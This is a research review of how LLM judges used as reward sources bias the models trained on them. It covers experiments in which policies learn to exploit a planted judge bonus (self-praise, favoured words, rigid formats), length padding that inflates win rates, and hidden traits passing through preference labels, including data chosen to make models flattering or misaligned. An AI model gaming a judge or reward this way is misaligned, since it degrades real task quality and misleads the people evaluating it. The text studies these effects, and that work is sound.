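In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a judge:

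1. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric.
2. A second copy of the model checked whether the answer had one particular feature, such as certain words, a rigid format, a blessing, or praise for itself.
3. Answers with the feature received a bonus of 0.5.
4. GRPO trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on the total, while the researchers tracked the original score and the bonus separately.

All the feedback came from models. The researchers tested the four biases on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. Its total score kept rising while the original rubric score fell or stopped improving. In all but one of these cases, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the start of exploitation.

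Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier when the feature was already common in successful answers at the start of training. On the instruction dataset, for example, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. As the policy learned to repeat successful answers, it also learned to repeat the favoured words in them.

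Lists and extra detail often accompany good answers, so a policy should learn a judge's preference for them early in training. This would help explain why length and formatting keep appearing in studies of trained models, while stranger preferences may go unnoticed.

The two cases without exploitation were blessings on the instruction dataset and the rigid format on the health dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to find. The exponential formula would still predict an increase at the optimum, but reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the policy actually writes.

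Exploitation also made the models worse at the tasks they were training for. The table shows benchmark scores for instruction following and health, with dashes where the policy didn't exploit the bias:

| Training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without the bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
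| Bonus for a rigid format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

The instruction-trained model that praised itself nevertheless scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the habits the self-praising model had learned raised its score with the benchmark's judge.

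These experiments show that a policy can find and exploit a judge's bias under GRPO, but they don't measure how much harm an ordinary judge does. The bonus was large, given that an original score above 0.5 counted as success. An ordinary judge usually has many biases at once, and each may be weaker than this bonus.

A model has less room to exploit a judge that filters training examples, because the model copies a fixed set of answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* by training Llama 3.1-8B on up to 50 answers that a GPT-4o judge had scored highly. The researchers had added biases to some of these answers.

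Gao and colleagues conclude that biased data harms the model trained on it, but their results support this only for one judge and a very small training set. With 50 training examples, the GPT-4o judge gave the model trained on clean answers 8.86 out of 10 and the model trained on biased answers 8.46. A second judge, JudgeLM, scored the biased version higher, at 8.57 against 8.51. When the researchers added 1,000 ordinary examples to each set, both judges scored the biased version higher, GPT-4o by 0.05 points and JudgeLM by 0.07.

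### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

None of the results so far shows how a model would have turned out with human labels instead. That requires training two policies that differ only in the source of their feedback. The best-known comparison is by Lee and colleagues at Google, who had PaLM 2 Large relabel the pairs in existing human preference datasets. They built the reward models and policies from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

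| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| People preferred the AI-feedback policy to the starting model | 71% | 63% | – |
| People preferred the human-feedback policy to the starting model | 73% | 64% | – |
| People preferred the AI-feedback policy to the human-feedback policy | 50% | 52% | – |

For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. They judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the version trained on human labels and 88% for the version trained on AI labels.

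The agreement figure for summaries is somewhat inflated. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same dataset, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence, which are presumably easier.

The average summary length rose from 132 characters to 164 after training on AI feedback and to 161 after training on human feedback. The judge's labels therefore didn't make the summaries noticeably longer than human labels did. This is the most direct evidence here on whether AI feedback adds length, though it covers only one task and an old judge.

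Because evaluators may prefer longer answers, the researchers also estimated the win rates at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for a ratio of 1. For summaries, the win rates against the starting model fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback, so more than half of each policy's advantage over a 50% tie was associated with length. The head-to-head win rate fell from 50% to 47%.

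Length mattered less in dialogue. After the length adjustment, both policies won 61% of helpful-dialogue comparisons, and the harmless rates became 78% for human feedback and 91% for AI feedback. The adjustment may remove too much, because a longer summary can be better by covering more of the post. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, but left it out when neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement after the adjustment.

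The 12-point gap in harmlessness is the largest difference between the two policies, and it favours AI feedback. The judge may have applied a more consistent standard than the people who labelled the data, or its labels may have made the policy refuse more often. A policy that refused every request would be 100% harmless, so this measure doesn't establish which policy people would rather use.

A judge's agreement with human labels was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. When Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 XS, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the policy's win rate against the starting model fell only from 71% to 68%. After correction for length, both win rates were 59%. Part of the small judge's error was probably position bias, which acts mostly as noise.

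Another test varied only the large judge's prompt. The prompt whose labels agreed better with people produced the better policy, even though the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate on human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%). Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs evidently does not fully predict how a reward model behaves once a policy starts to optimise against it.

### AlpacaFarm's comparison

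Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a less favourable result for AI feedback. They used PPO to train LLaMA 7B separately on three sources of preference labels for answers to 10,000 instructions. The labels came from crowd workers, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters made from several OpenAI models and prompts. The researchers flipped a quarter of the pool's choices to imitate human inconsistency. People then compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

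| Labels | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated raters with added noise | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% versus 66%). But training on its labels improved the model's win rate by 6 points, compared with 11 points for human labels. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap is probably real, but not certain.

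The choice of evaluators may partly explain why human feedback beat AI feedback in Dubois and colleagues' study but tied with it in Google's. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 crowd workers, who apparently both labelled the training data and compared the final models. The model trained on their labels could learn their particular tastes, an advantage that the model trained on GPT-4's labels didn't have. Google's human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected, so its model trained on human feedback probably had no such advantage.

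The training settings may also have differed. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point, including towards outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model.

Simulated raters gave the starting model a win rate of 36.7% and the model trained on the noisy simulated labels a win rate of 46.8%. Human raters saw no improvement, giving the two models win rates of 44% and 43%. A developer who relied on the simulated raters would have wrongly concluded that training had worked.

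AlpacaFarm's best-known result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between two rankings of training methods, such as PPO and simpler alternatives. In one ranking, simulated raters supplied both the training labels and the evaluation. In the other, people supplied both. The correlation supports using simulated raters to choose a training method, but it doesn't show that the resulting models are interchangeable, so it doesn't contradict the human win rates.

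Answers became longer with both kinds of feedback. The starting model averaged 278 characters. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training of the model, raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens but presumably means characters, since answers were limited to 300 tokens.) Because selection alone doubled the length, much of the growth must come from the reward model and not from the training algorithm.

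Dubois and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about the five most common causes of stress. The starting model named five in one sentence, and after PPO it wrote a numbered list explaining each. Many people would prefer the longer answer, and crowd workers and simulated raters in the study had almost the same overall preference for length. Training on human or AI feedback should therefore change answer length in the same direction.

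Both comparisons used models from 2023, and newer judges might do better or have different biases. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues still cited Lee and colleagues' study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Many results about current judges compare one form of AI feedback with another, as *RLAR* and Wang and colleagues do, so they don't show how training on these judges' labels compares with training on human labels.

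### Equal win rates and different behaviour

Two policies can tie in pairwise comparisons and still behave differently. For example, when users ask whether to accept a better job in another city, one policy might always prioritize career and advise moving, while the other always prioritizes friends and advises staying. If evaluators are evenly divided between the two answers, each policy wins half the comparisons.

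Different strengths can also cancel out in a win rate. In Google's study, researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, where the AI-feedback policy didn't. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended a summary with a question that wasn't in the original post. A test on 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may have been chance. If they were real, they could still be consistent with a 50% win rate.

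Win rates are also insensitive to rare faults. If training makes a policy give dangerous advice in 1% of its answers, its win rate falls by at most one point even if evaluators catch every case, and most would probably miss some. AlpacaFarm used 805 questions and had a standard error of 1.7 points, so it could not reliably detect a drop that small.

A bias that evaluators share with the judge is even harder to detect, because they count it as an improvement. If both the judge and the evaluators favor long summaries, a policy that has learned to pad its summaries will win more often. Google's study corrected for length, but that correction can't account for features that nobody measured.

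The way Lee and colleagues chose their final models may have made the two policies in that study more alike. They saved several versions of each policy during training, then chose one based on how often a language model preferred its outputs to the starting model's and on a dozen examples they inspected by hand. A judge therefore helped select even the policy trained on human labels, and the researchers might have discarded a version that people liked but the judge didn't.

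Win rates can miss differences between policies when evaluators have no preference between them. To find these differences, researchers can train two policies from the same starting model, with the same answer pairs and the same $\beta$, and change only the labels. They can then count how often each policy uses lists, refuses, flatters the user or recommends one option over another. Lee and colleagues' results allow this kind of comparison for length, which was almost the same for their policies, and for harmlessness, where the ratings were 12 points apart.

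## Whether values and hidden traits pass through a judge's labels

A judge's values could pass to a model trained on its labels in two ways. When one answer supports immigration and another opposes it, the judge can consistently choose the side it favors, and anyone who reads the pairs can see the pattern. The judge's values might also affect its choices between answers on unrelated subjects, even between two lists of random numbers, and people who audited those labels would find nothing to object to.

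### Stances before and after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances on contested topics during training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, climate action and immigration, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the 50 questions on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

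The models were Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training followed, with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model). The datasets came from different sources:

| Dataset | Stage | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5, in conversations with real users | No preference labels |
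| Alpaca | Fine-tuning | An older OpenAI model | No preference labels |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | Several language models | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF | Preference training | Language models | People |
| Synthetic pairs | Preference training | Qwen2.5-72B | The researchers, by rule |

Fine-tuning changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. After training on WildChat, Llama 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, it rose by 1 point, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in stance was a side effect of imitating another model's text.

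Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed the models' stances little. They attribute this to the pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as tone and length. The labellers, GPT-4 for UltraFeedback and people for HH-RLHF, therefore rarely had to choose between answers that expressed different values.

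Not every shift was small, though. On UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, more than the 15-point effect of Alpaca on immigration. Comparing the two datasets also can't show whether AI labels shift values more than human labels do, because the questions and answers differ as well as the labels.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues tested what happens when the labels do favour a value. They had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Instead of having a judge or human rater choose between the answers, they made one version of the dataset in which the supportive answer was always preferred and another in which the opposing answer was.

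These are the average changes over the 11 topics, calculated from the paper's results for Llama 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat:

| Method | Rise in support when labels favour support | Rise in opposition when labels favour opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | 5 points |
| DPO | 42 points | 49 points |
| SimPO | 17 points | 1 point |

DPO can change a model's stances. On abortion, it moved Llama 84 points towards support or 90 towards opposition, depending on the labels. The paper argues that DPO moves a model only partway when the labels go against its earlier leaning. The results for Qwen3-4B fit that claim, with average changes of 44 points towards support and 23 towards opposition, but the results for Llama don't.

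PPO and DPO have the same optimum, so a gap this large probably reflects how far each run got and shouldn't be taken as evidence that PPO protects a model's values. The learning rate for DPO was twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. In models that had started from Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 36 points on average, compared with 27 for DPO. The changes reported for Llama and Qwen in that condition are identical, so at least one set must be a misprint. If the figures are right for either model, PPO's effect isn't always small.

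These results are closer to an upper limit for AI feedback than to a forecast. The labels favoured one side every time, whereas a real judge might lean only slightly, and most training prompts don't raise such questions. When they do, a policy's own answers may differ in stance more often than the pairs in public datasets. If 10% of a policy's answers support immigration and the rest are neutral, two random answers will differ in stance 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and a judge that leans towards support can favour the supportive answer in each of those pairs. Even rare pairs can have a large effect, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with lists.

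Some evidence from deployed models suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters more than later training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the production models. The two versions of each model scored similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 user prompts. The team cautions against extending the result to other model families, and the tests cover safety rather than political or moral stances.

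This result also does not rule out an influence from judges, because a judge may help select the fine-tuning examples. In a follow-up post, the team at Google DeepMind reported that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. One possible reason is that text can carry a trait without any visible sign of it.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through text unrelated to the trait. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists became more likely to prefer owls.

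In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts as the same model learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations in nearly the same direction, and this shift also gives it the preference for owls. When the researchers undid the shift in trained students, over half of the trait disappeared. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

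The effect is also fragile. Blank and colleagues got it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and with optimizers that rescale the update to each weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Demonstrating the effect usually takes tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

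### Choosing between number lists

A teacher writes every number that its student learns from. A judge only chooses among answers that the student has written, which gives it far less room to pass anything on. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choosing is enough:

1. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B with no special prompt, the student, writes five continuations of a list of numbers.
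2. A second copy, the judge, has a prompt to love a particular animal. The researchers record the log-probability it gives to each list.
3. They subtract the log-probability that the judge gives to the same list with a neutral prompt.
4. The list with the largest difference becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest becomes the rejected answer.
5. One student trains on these labels and another on the same labels reversed.

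The subtraction in step 3 isolates the effect of the animal. Suppose a cat-loving judge gives list A a log-probability of −40 and list B −35, while the neutral judge gives them −41 and −35. The cat-loving judge would choose B if it went by probability alone, since B is much more likely. But the prompt about cats raises A's log-probability by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, so the procedure labels A as preferred. An ordinary judge doesn't subtract a neutral baseline, so these labels isolate the preference for cats much better than real AI feedback would.

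The students then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The table shows the results for DPO, apparently in percentage points of probability. The first two columns of figures compare each student with a control student trained on a neutral judge's labels. The gap is the difference between the students trained on normal and reversed labels.

| Animal | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
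|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The judge's choices shifted which animal the students named as their favourite when the judge preferred cats or lions, but hardly at all when it preferred pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with.

In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the judge labelled those. When students were fine-tuned to imitate the preferred lists, the gap grew from 1.2 to 1.9 for cats and from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions. With DPO, which had a much larger effect in the first round for cats and lions, the gap shrank for all three animals. The abstract's claim that the transfer strengthens over repeated rounds therefore holds only for students trained by imitation.

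Each label can carry about 4.3 bits of information, because there are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst list from five. The paper describes it as a single bit, which makes the result sound more surprising than it is. The error bars on the paper's win rates reflect only the number of questions, which are rewordings of one another, not how much the result might change if the researchers retrained the students.

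Magistrali and colleagues also tested a judge closer to an ordinary one, which compared two lists and named the one that better fitted its preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B and a prompt to love the animal, the student trained on normal labels favoured the animal more than the student trained on reversed labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Two students that didn't differ should each come out ahead about half the time, so these students moved in the wrong direction, because of either the labels or chance differences between training runs. The paper instead interprets the results as a lack of transfer. Judges already fine-tuned to favour the animal did somewhat better for lions and pandas, but the result for cats was still reversed.

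### Learning from a judge's full scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's whole score as the reward, without subtracting anything from it. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers and were trained with GRPO for 80 steps. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, either prompted to love an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list.

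This reward mostly teaches students to write lists that any copy of the model finds likely, and such training can change a student's taste in animals by accident. The researchers therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that favoured different animals. Let $B$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities that a student gives to the two animals' names, averaged over 40 questions about its preferences. For sloths and lemurs, the measure of transfer is

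$$S=\tfrac12\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ during training. In one version of the experiment, $B$ fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both students moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so $S$ is about 0.09. Without the paired run, it would have looked as if the sloth judge had taught its student to prefer lemurs.

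The experiment had 48 versions, one for each combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two because the starting model produced too few valid lists. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 would be expected to be a false alarm. An eighteenth just missed that threshold, and all 18 moved in the judge's direction. Under a stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the tests, 10 remain, though at a looser false-discovery rate of 10%.

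The effects are small. An $S$ of 0.035 means the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs by a factor of $e^{0.07}\approx1.07$ between the paired students. If one student split its probability equally between the names, the other would split it about 51.7 to 48.3. Across the 18 cells, the factor ranges from about 1.02 to 1.18.

### Four stages of transfer

Kim and Choi break the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

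Emission requires the judge's animal to affect how it scores the lists, which happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges gave relatively higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. They also slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. Changing the prompt from loving the animal to hating it left the number preferences largely intact, so the presence of the animal's name seems to matter more than the attitude toward it.

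**Absorption.** The lists the judge favours must also be ones that push the student towards that animal. For a first training step, the change in $S$ is approximately

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d_i\,k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For list $i$, $d_i$ is half the difference between the two judges' scores after GRPO has standardised them. The term $k_i$ measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student moves towards the first animal. If the judges disagree only about lists that have no connection with the student's taste in animals, the products cancel out and nothing transfers. Absorption before training predicted transfer moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49 across 35 cells.

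These small pushes must add up over 80 steps, though the student's lists change as it learns and the direction of the push can reverse. To test the cause, the researchers replaced each judge's score in two cells with the average of the two judges' scores. The students still changed about as much overall, but the preference no longer transferred. The part of the score on which the judges differed, a few per cent of its variance, must have carried the preference.

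The shift mostly did not carry over to the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a change in the chosen animal in two, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. In one cell with a fairly large $S$, the student's choice stayed the same because the shift did not reach the capitalised singular name that normally starts a direct answer.

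### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student. They had Qwen score Llama's lists and Llama score Qwen's, and no cell met their criterion. They also tried two judges with 8 billion parameters on eight of the successful cells and again detected no effect, even when judge and student came from the same family.

These judges still had measurable preferences related to their animals, but they favoured different lists from the student's own model, and their preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with that model's. Each test used only eight pairs of runs and could easily have missed a small effect, but over all 46 cells the transfer was clearly weaker with the other family's judge than with the student's own model as judge.

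Hidden effects can pass between model families when someone selects the data for that purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, 2026) scored existing preference pairs by how much a prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, raised a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. They kept only the highest-scoring pairs. Models trained on those pairs began answering in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish, and the effect also appeared in models with other architectures.

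Their explanation is that almost any pair has a slight positive or negative correlation with almost any behaviour. If each of 25,000 pairs pushes a model one unit towards or away from some behaviour at random, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{25{,}000}\approx158$. If the selected pairs also share a push of just 0.01 towards the behaviour, the shared pushes total 250. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to a dataset of 740,000 pairs and selected 25,000, about 3%, to make a model flattering or misaligned.

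The results across models probably differ because the material did. Ordinary answers have meaning, and models agree to some extent on which ones fit a given behaviour, whereas lists of numbers contain little except a model's own quirks. A judge that filters ordinary answers could therefore have a hidden influence on an unrelated student. But Aden-Ali and colleagues searched for the most suitable pairs, and there is no reason to expect a judge that selects for quality to pick them.

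### Rude and harsh dispositions

Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges whose prompts told them to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Six of the 12 conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs, showed transfer at the end of training. The student moved towards the judge's disposition in four of these and away from it in two. In one of those two, the Qwen student trained on numbers with the judge told to love rudeness ended up less inclined towards rudeness than the one trained with the paired judge.

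The paper presents the transfer of undesirable dispositions as a safety risk, and its largest effect was consistent. With a judge that loved harshness, the Qwen student trained on invented words shifted towards harshness by an average of 0.95 standard deviations. These are standard deviations between pairs of runs, so the figure measures how reliably the shift occurred, not how harsh the student became. The student had to describe its own style in the preference questions, and the choices implied by its answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. A student that is slightly more likely to describe itself as harsh may still answer users as gently as before.

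### From planted traits to ordinary judges

The experiments with lists show that a judge can pass on a preference that nobody intended the student to learn, through labels or scores on text that shows no sign of it. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary AI feedback does this to a noticeable degree. The researchers planted the preferences with prompts telling the judge to think about one animal constantly. When Kim and Choi named both animals in both judges' prompts and changed only which one the judge liked, the difference in scores fell to a fifth or less of its earlier size. An ordinary judge is more like the judges in that second test, because no conspicuous word in its prompt signals its values.

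The judges in the main experiments also had an unusual task. They rated lists by log-probability, and the intended preference didn't transfer reliably when Magistrali and colleagues had judges name the better of two lists instead. The lists also had no real quality to judge, so even a tiny preference could decide their ranking, as it can with any close pair.

Training at a larger scale could strengthen or weaken the transfer of traits. A production run lasts far longer than 80 steps and covers many more prompts, so a consistent shift has more time to build up. But Kim and Choi saw shifts reverse during training, and neither they nor Magistrali and colleagues tested a student larger than 7 billion parameters. A hidden preference is most likely to pass to the student when the judge is a copy of the same model, as in DeepSeek-V4, but such a judge has few preferences that the student lacks, apart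 from any that its prompt introduces.

Ordinary AI feedback more plausibly passes on a judge's visible values than its hidden traits. In *Value Drifts*, models trained with DPO closely followed the labels when the paired answers took opposite sides, and judges weigh some considerations differently from people. Values can pass through the labels of any judge, related to the student or not, if the answers differ in what they favour and the judge leans consistently one way. But those labels were artificial, as was the love of elephants, and the study didn't measure how often a real judge would have chosen each side.

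### What a direct test would compare

A direct test of value shift would compare two policies trained the same way, one on human labels and the other on labels from an ordinary judge with no planted trait. DPO would be a good training method because it doesn't use a separate reward model, which can introduce values of its own.

The test would also need a second group of human raters, recruited in the same way, and a third policy trained on their labels. The difference between the two policies trained on human labels would show how much variation to expect without a judge. Suppose those two policies support immigration in 30% and 32% of their answers, and the policy trained on the judge's labels does so in 40%. If repeated runs gave similar figures, the judge would have shifted the policy well beyond the variation between groups of people. Repeated runs are essential because, in Kim and Choi's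 experiments, the shift that paired students shared varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the judge's effect.

Bhatia and colleagues' questions would be a reasonable way to measure the stances, as long as people, or a model unrelated to the judge, classified the answers. The researchers could then retrain all the policies without any pairs that touched on immigration or related subjects. If the 40% fell back to about 31%, the judge's influence had come from the answers in those pairs, which people could read and relabel. If it stayed near 40%, the researchers would need to look for the cause in the labels on apparently unrelated answers.

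## What corrections remove and what they leave

Developers can correct a judge by changing its prompt, combining several verdicts, adjusting win rates afterwards, retraining the judge or editing its internal activations. They can also change the reward instead, for example by subtracting points for length. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on fixed sets of answers. Such tests can mislead when the judge is used for training, because removing one bias from the reward can lead the model being trained to exploit another.

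### Swapping answers and changing the prompt

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting a plain prompt as one of them, on the five judges from the padding test. The main results cover four alternatives to the plain prompt:

- **Swapping:** the judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts become a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores the answers on five general qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and gives a separate verdict.
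- **Reasoning:** the judge analyses the answers step by step before deciding.
- **Combined:** one prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge answers it in both orders.

The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better on the surface.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, swapping | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, swapping | LLMBar, combined |
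|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

The highest agreement on MT-Bench was 71.0% (kappa 0.549), for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy. This is above the rate at which two people agreed on MT-Bench in 2023, so there may be little room for improvement. Each comparison cost about $0.001, a fifteenth of what Claude Sonnet 4 cost with the same strategy.

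Four strategies and five judges make 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, so a few could look significant by chance. The paper reports in some places that three gains survive correction for this, and in others that two do, because it uses two statistical tests. With a regression, the surviving gains are the combined strategy for Claude Sonnet 4 (11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5), and reasoning alone for Claude Sonnet 4 (7.3). With McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one method is right and the other is wrong, the gain from reasoning alone does not survive.

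Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of the drop comes from counting conflicting verdicts as ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always an error there. In the MT-Bench sample, by contrast, people called 24% of comparisons a tie. For training labels, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, keeps weak preferences that the tie rule would discard.

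Removing position bias can also expose another bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open models as judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both answer orders raised agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5% overall, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on LLMBar's adversarial questions. The better answer there is usually the shorter one, so a preference for length led the judges to the wrong answer more than half the time. Position bias had partly hidden this effect by making their verdicts more random.

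Agreement can rise without bias falling. With Soumik's combined strategy, the preference for padded answers rose for four of the five judges, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to +0.28) and Claude Sonnet 4 (from −0.12 to +0.14). Each score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the individual changes are uncertain. Reasoning alone reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but the combined strategy raised it to 0.73.

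The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about two points, and none of the changes was significant. But the rubric used the same general criteria for every question, and the judge's choice of winner didn't have to match its scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about rubrics written for a particular question, such as the one for the bond example.

### Win rates at equal length

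AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. They first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b\text{ on }x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

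Here $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the overall quality gap between model $m$ and baseline $b$, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures the effect of length. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of question $x$, which may affect the two models differently. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over $N$ questions gives the length-controlled win rate:

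$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_x\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

If two models are equally good, $\phi_m$ is 0.5, and $m$'s answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. The judge then picks the longer answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% without the length term.

The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

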